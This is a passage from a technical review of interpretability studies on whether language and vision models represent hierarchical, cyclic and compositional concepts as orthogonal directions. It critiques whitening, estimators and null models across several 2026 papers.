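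They first repeated Park and colleagues' comparison with random word pairs to check that each contrast has a direction. Most contrasts passed clearly. Closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish gave a weaker signal, but still a stronger one than random word pairs did.

That was the study's only comparison with random words. The evidence for the right angles is a heatmap of causal inner products, which are close to zero for most pairs of contrasts that don't share a language. Whitening alone could produce this, so Marinov and colleagues rely on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages.

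They also report that the languages of a family form a simplex, which is largely the same observation as the right angles. If each language has one vector, the eight vectors are the corners of a shape, and a contrast such as French⇒German is an edge between two of them. In a regular simplex, any two edges that share no corner are perpendicular, like opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 210 have no language in common, and a nearly regular simplex would make all 210 nearly orthogonal. Eight random vectors in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional space would give both the simplex and the right angles.

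In their plots, the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a vector for "Germanic". Almost any four vectors would form a tetrahedron. If the Germanic word set combines the words of its four languages, as Park and colleagues' method would require, its overlap with the individual languages' word sets is enough to explain the right angle too.

The distances within each simplex are more informative, because similar languages lie closer together, which random word lists wouldn't reproduce. Spelling might account for some of this. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and the single token these languages share for such words brings them closer together regardless of what the model has learned about them. A useful null model would keep the shared tokens and shuffle the rest.

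### Texts about mathematical structures

Gangloff's study examines hidden layers and uses whole texts instead of single tokens. Mathematics is a convenient subject because its hierarchy is exact. Fields, for example, are a strict subset of rings. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts, with instructions not to name the concept. The study represented each text by a second model's internal vector at the text's last token.

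Each structure has its own collection of texts, so a text about fields isn't also in the collection for rings, and shared examples can't produce a right angle. This may be why Park and colleagues' estimator gave a cosine of −0.67 to −0.68 between a parent and the step to its child. Random parents gave nearly the same result, and both are close to the −0.71 expected when parent and child are orthogonal and equally long.

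However, the whitening may have caused part of this failure. The test used at most 2,880 texts (32 structures with up to 90 texts each), but even the smaller of the two models has internal vectors with 3,584 entries. Whitening a set with fewer points than dimensions makes all the points equally far apart, just as it turned "king", "man" and "woman" into an equilateral triangle. The averages of any two separate groups of texts would then be nearly orthogonal, whatever the texts were about.

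The effect would be weaker if the covariance came from a larger pool. However, the texts for all 201 concepts would number at most 18,090, or about five per dimension, compared with 125 tokens per dimension in Gemma's vocabulary.

The plain averages avoid this problem because they involve no whitening. Gangloff measured how strongly a child's texts score on the parent's vector, relative to the parent's own texts. A ratio of 1 would mean that the step from parent to child is at a right angle to the parent's vector. The ratio averaged 0.72 to 0.85 for parents and 0.52 to 0.59 for ancestors two steps up. If the vectors have equal lengths, the ratio for parents corresponds to an angle of 106 to 112 degrees, compared with about 132 degrees after whitening. So the law fails with or without whitening, but by much less under the ordinary dot product. In the WordNet experiments, it held only with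 whitening.

### Distance without direction

A ratio below 1 could still reflect the hierarchy if it were higher for ancestors than for other structures. But ancestors also tend to be nearby in the hierarchy, and nearby structures have similar vectors whether or not they are ancestors. Gangloff therefore compared each ancestor only with unrelated structures at the same distance in the hierarchy, using 97 structures, 520 ancestor pairs and four models.

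The ancestor had the higher ratio in only 49% to 55% of these comparisons. The vectors also barely indicated which of two structures includes the other. If they did, texts about fields should score higher on "ring" than texts about rings score on "field", but the corresponding inequality held for 54% to 59% of ancestor pairs. Every confidence interval included 50%, though some were wide. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the interval for the comparison with unrelated structures ran from 43% to 66%, so a moderate effect remains possible.

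Counts of words and word pairs in the same texts gave nearly identical results. The counts also reproduced the ratio's decline with distance, and the models' vectors no longer showed that decline once the part predictable from the counts was removed. This fits the co-occurrence theory, in which the similarity of two words depends on the distance between them in the tree. That distance is the same in both directions, so it can't encode which concept includes the other.

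The models do represent a closely related one-way relation. Gangloff trained a probe to judge statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" from the internal vector at the last token. That statement is false, but it is a near miss because S₃ is a group. For each structure, the training data contained only statements about other structures, so the probe couldn't memorise its members. The probe ranked true statements above near misses about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% for a probe on word counts.

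The concept vectors also failed on membership, which differs from inclusion because it relates an object to a structure rather than relating two structures. Scoring objects by a structure's vector ranked members above non-members only 44% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, the layer and the type of text.

Gangloff got much better results by averaging the vectors at the names of member objects in questions such as "Is ℤ a group?" and subtracting the same average for non-members. The earlier method averaged texts about a structure. The new direction ranked members above non-members 82% to 89% of the time on questions about objects that weren't used to compute it. It is still a difference between two averages from the same model, so a concept vector that lacks hierarchical structure may reflect the choice of texts and token position, and the model may have that structure elsewhere.

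### A parent at the centre of its children

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for hidden layers. They studied 25 vision models and 19 language models, using concepts from ImageNet-22K, a collection of photographs that uses WordNet's categories. For each concept, they averaged its members' vectors after whitening them with the covariance of each model's internal vectors.

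The table gives their averages for real parents and for unrelated concepts in the parent's place.

| Cosine between | Real parent | Unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Parent and step to child | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Steps to two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The right angle held on average at every layer. For individual pairs in four of the models, the cosines spread symmetrically around zero.

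All three values for real parents would follow if a parent's vector were the average of its children's vectors. If four children have equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.36, the cosine between each child and their average is 0.72. Subtracting the average from each child gives four difference vectors, each exactly perpendicular to the average. These sum to zero, so the cosine between any two of them is −0.33.

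The right angle doesn't require such a regular arrangement. If p is the average of k children c₁ to cₖ, then

(1/k) Σ (cᵢ − p)·p = p·p − p·p = 0.

The dot product for an individual child can be positive or negative, but the dot products average to zero for any set of vectors, including random ones. This matches the symmetric spread that Shang and colleagues found.

A parent would sit at the centre of its children if it shared their photographs. New photographs for "mammal" would have almost the same average if they showed dogs, cats and horses in the same proportions. Either way, the right angle would follow from what the photographs depict, regardless of how a model arranges dogs relative to cats. The unrelated concepts in the table don't rule this out, because their examples aren't a mixture of the children's examples.

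In Gangloff's texts, by contrast, a textbook passage about rings has its own typical subject matter. It isn't a random mixture of passages about fields, integral domains and division rings, so there is no reason for its vector to lie at the centre of theirs. The vision and language study also had far more data for its whitening. It reduced each model's vectors to 500 dimensions, then fitted the whitening to 10,000 examples, or 20 per dimension.

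Shang and colleagues' stronger finding comes from comparing different models. They fitted one rotation or reflection between each pair of models on 10,000 concepts and tested it on 10,000 others. After this alignment, the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine of 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models, and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. The study also compared steps between individual inputs, and in that test untrained networks had cosines near zero.

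Rotations preserve angles, so these results mean that different training runs produce similar angles between concepts, at least after whitening. Yao and colleagues wanted this kind of evidence before anyone claimed that an angle holds across runs. It supports the view that the geometry is reproducible, but it does not support any particular angle. If the geometry comes from word co-occurrence, as Nava and Wyart argue, models trained on similar text should also have similar geometry.

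### Readable hierarchies without angles

A model could represent a hierarchy linearly without following any rule about orthogonality. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* gives evidence of linear representation for multi-token names, in the intermediate layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The hierarchies cover places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

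The method starts from a text such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". It fits a linear map from the vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer to the vector for "Japan" at a later one, then inverts the map to get a direction for "part of Japan" in the earlier layer. To prevent memorisation, the researchers fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

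| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Correct parent | Successful change of parent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's vectors | 40% | 16% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Inverted linear map | 75% | 56% |

The last column shows how often subtracting the old parent's direction and adding the new parent's made the new parent more probable than the old one. This worked 0.14% of the time with random directions of the same length. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers among concepts at the same depth, accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8% across the four models. These are good controls for whether the directions carry information about particular parents, but they don't test angles, which the study didn't measure.

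One of its experiments does test a consequence of the geometric laws. Under the second form of hierarchical orthogonality, moving a concept from one sibling category to another should leave their shared parent unchanged. The researchers changed a city's country to another in the same region, for example from Japan to China, then asked the model about the city's region and continent. The law predicts that these answers will stay correct, and they did 85% of the time.

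However, the edits changed the country only 42% of the time, so many of the unchanged answers may come from edits that had little effect. For example, plain averages preserved the region and continent slightly more often, at 87%, but changed the country only 29% of the time. The preservation rate would be better evidence if it counted only cities whose country had changed.

Changing the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made the model favour Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia, without a separate edit for either. Across all the places, edits that changed the country to one on another continent succeeded for the continent 63% of the time but for the country only 30%. The country's direction therefore carries information about the levels above it. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' theory, in which a child's vector contains its parent's, but it doesn't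 show that the parent's vector is perpendicular to the rest of the child's.

A map fitted to one domain could often identify parents in another, but its directions were much worse at changing the model's answers there. In Qwen3 14B, parents were often readable but hard to change. Both results are further examples of the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses.

### Perfect probes at several different angles

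Moral concepts show clearly that the accuracy of probes doesn't determine the angle between their directions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. Each probe detects a category from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into areas such as care, fairness and loyalty. The training data for each category were 32 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic.

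For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes in the same way on non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment. Another set of non-moral probes shared the same 40 neutral sentences instead of using matched ones.

| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Best accuracy | Average cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral | Matched to each concept | 100% | 0.01 |
| Six moral | Matched to each concept | 94% to 100% | 0.26 |
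| Six non-moral | Shared by all concepts | 100% | 0.53 |

The probes are about equally accurate, but their average cosines range from almost 0 to more than 0.5. Each accuracy is the best result from 16 layers, measured on as few as 16 test sentences, so small differences in accuracy mean little. For the non-moral concepts, the choice of comparison sentences accounted for most of the difference in cosines. If the concepts' vectors are orthogonal to each other and to a neutral vector of equal length, subtracting the neutral vector from each gives pairwise cosines of 0.5. The average cosine of 0.53 is therefore close to what shared comparison texts would produce from unrelated concepts.

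The estimator matters as well. Replacing probe weights with differences of averages raised the cosine between moral concepts from 0.22 to 0.41.

The contrast between 0.26 and 0.01 is better evidence of structure, because the moral and non-moral probes used the same method. The six moral directions have something in common, although Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could be emotional intensity rather than morality. This contrast doesn't refute the law for freely varying concepts, because all the cosines use the ordinary dot product and the six categories may be better described as children of one concept, "moral". Sibling concepts also had similar vectors in the WordNet experiments.

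Angles and accuracy also changed differently during training. At the start, the average cosine was 0.06 and accuracy was at chance. By step 5,000, the cosine had risen to 0.34 and accuracy to 97%. Over the next 31,000 steps, accuracy hardly changed while the cosine fell to 0.29.

The theory also predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The probe directions showed no sign of this grouping, but the test could hardly have detected it, because six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10.

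### Layer, estimator, overlap and null model

The table sorts the six studies by the features most likely to explain their disagreements. "Overlap" refers to whether a parent's examples include those of its children.

| Study | Layer | Estimator | Overlap | Null model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Final hidden layer | Differences of averages | No hierarchy tested | Same eigenvalues, random eigenvectors | Whitening doesn't improve transfer |
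| Marinov and colleagues | Output | Differences between translations | Complete, if families pool their languages' words | None for angles or simplices | Near-right angles and simplices |
| Gangloff | Middle | Averages, and Park and colleagues' estimator | None | Random parents, equally distant structures, word counts | No right angle |
| Shang and colleagues | All | Whitened averages | Possible | Unrelated concepts as parents | Right angle on average |
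| *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* | Intermediate | Inverted linear map | Angles not measured | Shuffled answers, random directions | Parents readable and partly steerable |
| Reblitz-Richardson | All | Probe weights | No hierarchy tested | Matched non-moral concepts | Average cosine of 0.26 |

The choice of estimator explains some of the conflict over hierarchies. Whitening with too few texts pushes all concepts towards orthogonality, which moves the angle between a parent and the step to its child away from 90 degrees. But whitening can't be the whole explanation, because Gangloff also found no right angle using plain averages. The choice of layer doesn't explain the conflict, since one study found right angles at every depth and another found none in the middle layers.

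Overlap between a parent's examples and its children's fits the pattern best, if overlap includes cases where the parent's examples are new but mix the same kinds of things. The WordNet categories overlap by construction and photographs of mammals probably do too, but texts written separately about rings and fields don't. None of the null models for the right angles preserved this mixture while removing the meaning, so the positive results could reflect either a law about the model or a property of the examples.

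A simple check with Gangloff's texts would be to replace the texts about rings with an equal mixture of the texts about each kind of ring in the study. With plain averages, the dot product between "ring" and the step from it to each kind of ring would then average exactly zero, in the same model and at the same layer where the original texts gave an obtuse angle.

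## Ordered and cyclic concepts

Most tests of the simplex law used categories whose members have no natural order, such as mammals and birds. Days, months and numbers are ordered, and language models often place their vectors along curves. A probe can read every value on such a curve even when some pairs of values are farther apart than others.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. A probe for Monday can use Monday's vector as its weights. Monday then scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same method works for the other six days. All seven days are perfectly decodable, even though their vectors span only two dimensions instead of the six that a simplex with seven corners spans.

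If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the distance between two days k steps apart is 2 sin(180°·k/7). Neighbours such as Monday and Tuesday are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are separated by 1.56, and days three steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle, are separated by 1.95. In a regular simplex, all 21 distances would be equal.

If the unembedding vectors of the days lay on such a circle, the days' scores would rise and fall in a single wave around the week. The two most likely days would then always be neighbours, so no hidden state could make Monday and Wednesday the top two. The simplex theorem assumes the model can produce any distribution over the days, which requires more than two dimensions.

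### From a circle to a simplex

The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues explains the extra dimensions. If the co-occurrence of two words depends only on their distance around a cycle, each word's coordinates are sines and cosines of its position. For the seven days of the week, the first pair of coordinates goes around a circle once per week, the second pair twice and the third pair three times, which makes six dimensions.

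The table shows how the distances change with the radii of the second and third circles when the first has radius 1. The effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It is 2 for a flat circle and 6 for a regular simplex with seven corners.

| Second and third radii | One day apart | Two days apart | Three days apart | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
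| 0 and 0 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.58 | 1.96 | 2.1 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.13 | 4.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 6.0 |

The second row is strictly a simplex, although its distances differ from those of the flat circle by less than 0.04. The last three rows are all simplices, so we can infer almost nothing about the weekdays' spacing from knowing that they "form a simplex". Whitening the seven vectors with their own covariance would make any of these simplices regular, as it did with "king", "man" and "woman".

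Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between calendar words falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. For seven evenly spaced words, their formula gives second and third radii of at least 0.55 and 0.45, as in the third row. Plots show a clean circle because they include only the components with the most variance.

The extra circles appear to be even larger in large models. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, found an effective dimension of 4.8 for the weekdays in Gemma 4 31B and 5.0 in Qwen 3.5 27B. Both values are closer to that of a regular simplex than to that of a flat circle, although errors in the estimated vectors may have inflated them somewhat.

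The extra components also help linear probes. Historical years form an open curve with ripples, but a probe can still recover the year as a number by adding waves of different frequencies until the sum approximates a straight line. A linear readout of the year is therefore not evidence that the years lie on a line. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced words the squared error falls roughly as one over the number of components used, and they found the predicted decline for years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia.

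### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle suggests that the points between two days also have a meaning, such as Monday evening. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by fitting a smooth closed curve through the average weekday vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. In the plane of the weekdays, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees that even spacing would give. But when the researchers moved an early layer's vector around the curve at constant speed, the output changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between.

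Clock times shifted the vector for a day towards its neighbours by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along the direction from early to late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane. The law predicts a right angle because time of day and day of the week vary independently. However, a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 89 degrees from any given plane, so the result is weak evidence for the law.

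The model may not use the circle for calendar arithmetic either. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the same model computes "six months after August" with the base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts the sum back to a position on the circle in late layers.

### Ribbons and tori in arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined 108 concepts involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as the operands, the carries and the digits of the answer. They tested each concept at five layers in each of three models, for a total of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. The concept was decodable in 1,445 of these, or 89%. They counted a concept as decodable if the average vectors for its values differed more than they would with shuffled labels, which is a weaker condition than accuracy on new examples.

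The concepts shared much of their space. On average, 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication had clearly smaller angles between their subspaces than random subspaces of the same size would. Arithmetic explains some of this overlap. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer and the first carry.

The orthogonality law applies only to concepts that vary freely, such as the two numbers in an addition, but Kumar and colleagues report averages over all pairs of concepts. In multiplication, even the two numbers don't vary freely, because the study kept only the 3,023 of 10,000 problems whose answers were single tokens, which excludes most pairs of large numbers.

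They compared how well six named curves and surfaces explained the vectors, with a penalty for unused flexibility and a cubic polynomial as the baseline. They repeated the analysis after removing the direction of the answer token and after rescaling every vector to length 1. Of the resulting 1,457 fits, the best shape was a ribbon in 1,208 and a torus in 230. A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the value. If its period is ten, 23 and 33 are at the same point of the turn but at different places along the ribbon. A torus combines two circles with different periods. In all 338 of the most strongly supported comparisons, the best shape was one of these two.

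These results depend on which candidates the study compared. None was a simplex with freely placed corners, so the study shows which of the candidate curves fits best but does not test whether a curve fits better than a set of unordered points.

Kumar and colleagues ran two further tests. To test whether a shape belonged to the concept itself, they removed the directions of related concepts and counted the shape as the concept's own only if its advantage over the baseline then grew. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) passed. To test whether the model uses a shape, they removed the directions it occupied and measured the effect on the answer. Only 46 cells, 37 with ribbons and 9 with tori, passed all the tests.

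A concept's own shapes affected the answer about as often as the others did (41% compared with 42%). On average, removing the shape's directions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and removing everything the probe used lowered it by 12.6. The shapes therefore affect the output, but many belong to a group of related quantities rather than to the one the researcher probed.

### An order given in the prompt

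The arrangement of a concept's values can also change with the prompt. David and Fomin told models that the days of the week followed a new order, such as one starting with Wednesday and Monday, and that the normal order did not apply. They then asked questions about individual days or merely mentioned them. For each day, they averaged the vectors at the prompt's last token. They scored the geometry by computing the rank correlation between the distances among these averages and the distances around a ring.

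In Gemma 4 31B, the correlation averaged 0.87 with the order in the prompt and −0.03 with the usual order. For months, the averages were 0.81 and 0.05. Musical notes, which the model normally arranges in a line by pitch, also moved into the order in the prompt.

The label-shuffle control kept the measured vectors but randomly reassigned their names, 2,000 times for each new order. This preserves every length, angle and distance, so it tests whether the right days are neighbours without testing the shape itself. For days, months, clock hours, zodiac signs and notes, all ten new orders scored significantly better than the shuffles in both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The p-values for days and notes were at most 0.008, and could not be much lower because 14 of the 5,040 ways to label a ring of seven give the same ring.

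The score uses only ranks, so it can't distinguish the first three rows of the weekday table, which would all score a perfect 1. A nearly regular simplex scores as well as a flat circle if neighbours are even slightly closer together. The effective dimension of the rearranged weekdays was 4.0 in Gemma and 3.8 in Qwen, so they did not form a flat circle either.

The result also depends on the model and the token position measured. The usual order remained at the token for the day, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the prompt. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the usual order had the higher correlation even there, at 0.44 compared with 0.10 for the new order.

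When the prompt instead arranged the seven days as a family tree, days at the same depth moved close together. In a similar tree of unrelated nouns, parents and children were the farthest apart of all pairs. In the WordNet categories, by contrast, parents and children had similar vectors. A hierarchy defined in a prompt therefore need not have the same geometry as one the model learned from text.

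David and Fomin also replaced the internal vector for the day in a question with the vector for another day. Gemma 4 31B then always output the day that followed the replacement day in whichever order the prompt gave. They note that this shows the model uses the day's identity, but doesn't show that it uses the ring to find the next day.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports that a model can represent the same 16 words from one prompt as both a grid and a ring at once, in orthogonal subspaces. The analysis uses principal components, which are orthogonal by construction, so the orthogonality may add little to the finding that both arrangements are present.

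### A curve of averages and the probes that read it

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) studied a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. They call the distribution the model has inferred the model's "belief".

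When the mean of the numbers ranged from 300 to 700, the internal vectors formed a smooth curve. A linear classifier distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But no single direction separated neighbouring values along the whole curve, and a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby pairs of values.

Sarfati and colleagues therefore distinguish the geometry of the activations (where the vectors for different values lie) from the geometry of the probes (how the weight vectors that read those values relate to each other). This extends the distinction between encoding and decoding directions to curves. Suppose a model stores a value t at the point (t, t²). The weights (1, 0) read t everywhere, but as t increases, the activation moves in the direction (1, 2t), which is parallel to the weights at t = 0 and 63 degrees away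 from them at t = 1. A matrix of cosines between probes would show one direction, even though the activations follow a curve.

Steering by adding half the difference between the average vectors for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the width close to the original.

The mean and the standard deviation of the numbers vary freely, so they are also relevant to the orthogonality law. In plots, the curves for changing the mean and the standard deviation appeared to be at right angles. But when Sarfati and colleagues added the two displacements to predict the vectors for other combinations, the predictions were inaccurate. Adding the displacements would have worked if each concept had a fixed direction, so the right angle where the curves cross doesn't describe the rest of the surface.

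### Linear concepts and tangent planes

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate concepts that have a fixed direction from those that follow a curve. They treat the internal vectors that occur in practice as points on a curved surface. The tangent plane at each point, which can have many more than two dimensions, contains the directions in which one can move a short distance without leaving the surface.

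Strengthening a linear concept moves the vector along a fixed direction c, so c lies in the tangent plane. The concept's contribution to the vector is a multiple of c, so it lies there too. On a circle centered at the origin, however, the direction of movement is always perpendicular to the vector.

For example, let h = (cos θ, sin θ, s), where θ is a weekday's position on a circle and s is the strength of a linear concept. The tangent plane at h contains (−sin θ, cos θ, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Projecting h onto it gives (0, 0, s), which is the linear part. The remainder, (cos θ, sin θ, 0), represents the weekday.

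Mackey and colleagues first tested the method on a small network they had trained on two tasks, adding numbers modulo 53 and reconstructing a list of eight numbers. The network represented the addition task on circles. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reconstruct the list but added no better than chance. When they kept only the remainder, it could still add but reconstructed the list much worse.

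The table shows how highly a readout of the internal vector ranked words relevant to the task, such as the corrected form of a typo, in three language models. It gives the median rank within each task, averaged over six tasks, and lower is better.

| Model | Whole vector | Tangent part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

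The tangent part contained most of the information that the readout could recover. Arithmetic was an exception in OLMo and Llama, where the tangent part did worse than the whole vector, as one would expect if numbers lie on curves, but in Qwen the tangent part did better. The estimates of the tangent planes are also uncertain, because two methods gave planes that hardly overlapped in OLMo.

Whether a vector lies entirely in its tangent plane depends on the choice of origin but not on the inner product. When it lies only partly in the plane, the sizes of the tangent part and the remainder depend on both. After whitening with the covariance of the internal vectors, the average rank in Llama improved from 279 to 87 for the remainder and worsened from 19 to 24 for the tangent part. The division into linear and curved parts therefore depends on the choice of inner product, as the angles between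 concepts do.

Linear concepts have the same direction everywhere, so a single global angle between them makes sense once one has chosen an inner product. The direction of a curved concept changes from point to point. Around the flat weekday circle, the step from one day to the next turns by 51 degrees each time, and the seven steps add up to zero, so averaging them would give no direction for "next day". Park and colleagues test whether a concept has a direction by comparing each word pair with the average of the others. In that test, every weekday step would have a cosine of −1.

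One can still measure the angle between a curved concept and another direction at a particular point, such as Monday, or compare a fixed direction with the whole plane of the circle, as Gupta and colleagues did for clock time.

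## What orthogonal structure provides that decodability does not

Geometric structure has practical value if it lets a model do something that decodability alone would not. The main candidate is compositional generalisation, which means recognising familiar concepts in new combinations. Suppose we train a linear classifier for shape on an image model's vectors for blue circles, blue squares and red circles. Its ability to classify red squares correctly depends on where the model places the four combinations relative to each other.

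### Four conditions for colour and shape

Such an arrangement can meet four conditions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Separable: a linear classifier can tell the values of each concept apart in every combination.
2. Shared direction: changing a concept's value moves the vector in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are.
3. Additive: the vector is a sum of one part per concept, so the step also has the same length everywhere.
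4. Orthogonal: the steps for different concepts are at right angles.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines the first three formally. A shared direction means that when two inputs differ only in one concept, their vectors differ by αv, where v is fixed and α can vary from pair to pair. Additivity means that α is always 1.

Each arrangement below meets one condition and fails the next.

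| Arrangement | Blue circle | Blue square | Red circle | Red square | Step from circle to square (blue; red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 0); (4, 2) |
| Shared direction for shape | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 0); (4, 0) |
| Additive | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 0); (2, 0) |
| Orthogonal | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0); (2, 0) |

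In the separable arrangement, a first coordinate above 1 always means a square and a second coordinate above 1 always means red. But the step from circle to square for red shapes is at 27 degrees to the same step for blue shapes. In the next arrangement, these two steps are parallel, but the one for red shapes is twice as long. In the additive arrangement, they are identical, but the step from blue to red is (2, 2), which is at 45 degrees to the step from circle to square.

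Only shape has a shared direction in the second arrangement, and that is unavoidable. Suppose the shape step is s for blue and αs for red, and the colour step is t for circles and βt for squares. Changing colour and then shape takes the blue circle to the same red square as changing shape and then colour, so t + αs = s + βt, or (α − 1)s = (β − 1)t. If s and t aren't parallel, α and β must both be 1. So if every concept has a shared direction and no two of these directions are parallel, the arrangement must be additive.

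Replacing every (a, b) with (a − b, b) turns the additive arrangement into the orthogonal one. Like any invertible change of coordinates, this preserves the first three conditions, so orthogonality is the only condition that depends on the inner product.

### Parallel steps and transfer

Real vectors meet these conditions only approximately, so researchers measure the fit with scores from neuroscience. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the steps for one concept in different contexts. For shape, it is 0.89 in the separable arrangement and 1 in the other three. Cross-condition generalisation performance is a classifier's accuracy on combinations missing from its training data.

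Yang and colleagues derive an approximate link between the two. Train a shape classifier on red examples, using the difference between the averages as its weights, and test it on blue ones. If the blue scores are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is

Φ(−αD / 2σ),

where α is now the cosine between the red and blue steps, D is the distance between the blue averages, σ is the spread of the blue scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is four times σ, the error is 2% for parallel steps, 16% for a cosine of 0.5 and 50% for perpendicular steps. A classifier trained on both colours might be accurate in all three cases, so ordinary decoding accuracy would not reveal the difference.

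The formula assumes that we recentre the threshold on the blue examples. Without recentring, parallel steps don't guarantee that a classifier trained on one colour works on the other. In the additive arrangement, a classifier trained only on blue shapes has its threshold at 1 on the first coordinate. The red circle is at 2, so the classifier misclassifies it as a square. In the orthogonal arrangement, the red circle is at 0, and the same threshold works for both colours.

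### A theorem about new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under strict conditions only the orthogonal arrangement will do. They keep the model's vectors fixed and train a linear classifier for each concept on some of the combinations. They then impose three requirements:

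- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the space receives the right label for every concept.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

The theorem covers k yes-or-no concepts, with classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. The three requirements hold if and only if the vectors are additive and the steps for different concepts are orthogonal.

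With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. In the additive arrangement, leaving out the red square produces the rule "square if the first coordinate minus the second exceeds 1", which classifies the red square correctly. Leaving out the blue square instead produces "square if the first coordinate exceeds 3", which misclassifies the blue square as a circle because its first coordinate is 2. In the orthogonal arrangement, any three combinations produce the same correct rule.

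### Where the right angle comes from

The proof starts from the known result that, when a line can separate the classes, gradient descent moves the classifier towards the one with the widest margin. That classifier's weights point along the shortest segment between the two classes, where each class includes all the points between its examples. The weights keep growing during training, which would push every probability towards 0 or 1, so the proof fixes the weights' scale by giving the examples nearest the boundary a score of +1 or −1.

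The remaining steps are easiest to follow for training sets built around one combination:

1. Only one example in the set has the opposite value of a given concept, such as one square among circles. As the only member of its class, it must lie on the margin.
2. Every combination is the lone example in some permitted set, and stability means that all these sets give the same classifier. Every combination therefore scores exactly +1 or −1, depending only on its value for that concept.
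3. The shortest segment from the lone example must end at the combination that differs from it only in that concept. Ending at a mixture of several combinations would contradict the scores of the other classifiers.
4. Changing the concept therefore always moves the vector by 2w/|w|², where w is the classifier's weight vector. This makes the vectors additive.
5. Changing colour doesn't alter the shape score, so the colour step is perpendicular to the shape classifier's weights. Those weights are parallel to the shape step, so the two steps are perpendicular.

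The theorem uses the ordinary dot product because the margin is defined using ordinary length. If we whitened the vectors before training the classifiers, the theorem would require right angles in the whitened space instead. The inner product therefore depends on how we train the classifiers.

### Why decodable concepts need not be orthogonal

Decodability is a much weaker condition than the theorem's three requirements. Uselis and colleagues construct examples in which linear classifiers classify perfectly, but a sum of one part per concept explains only 32% to 83% of the variance.

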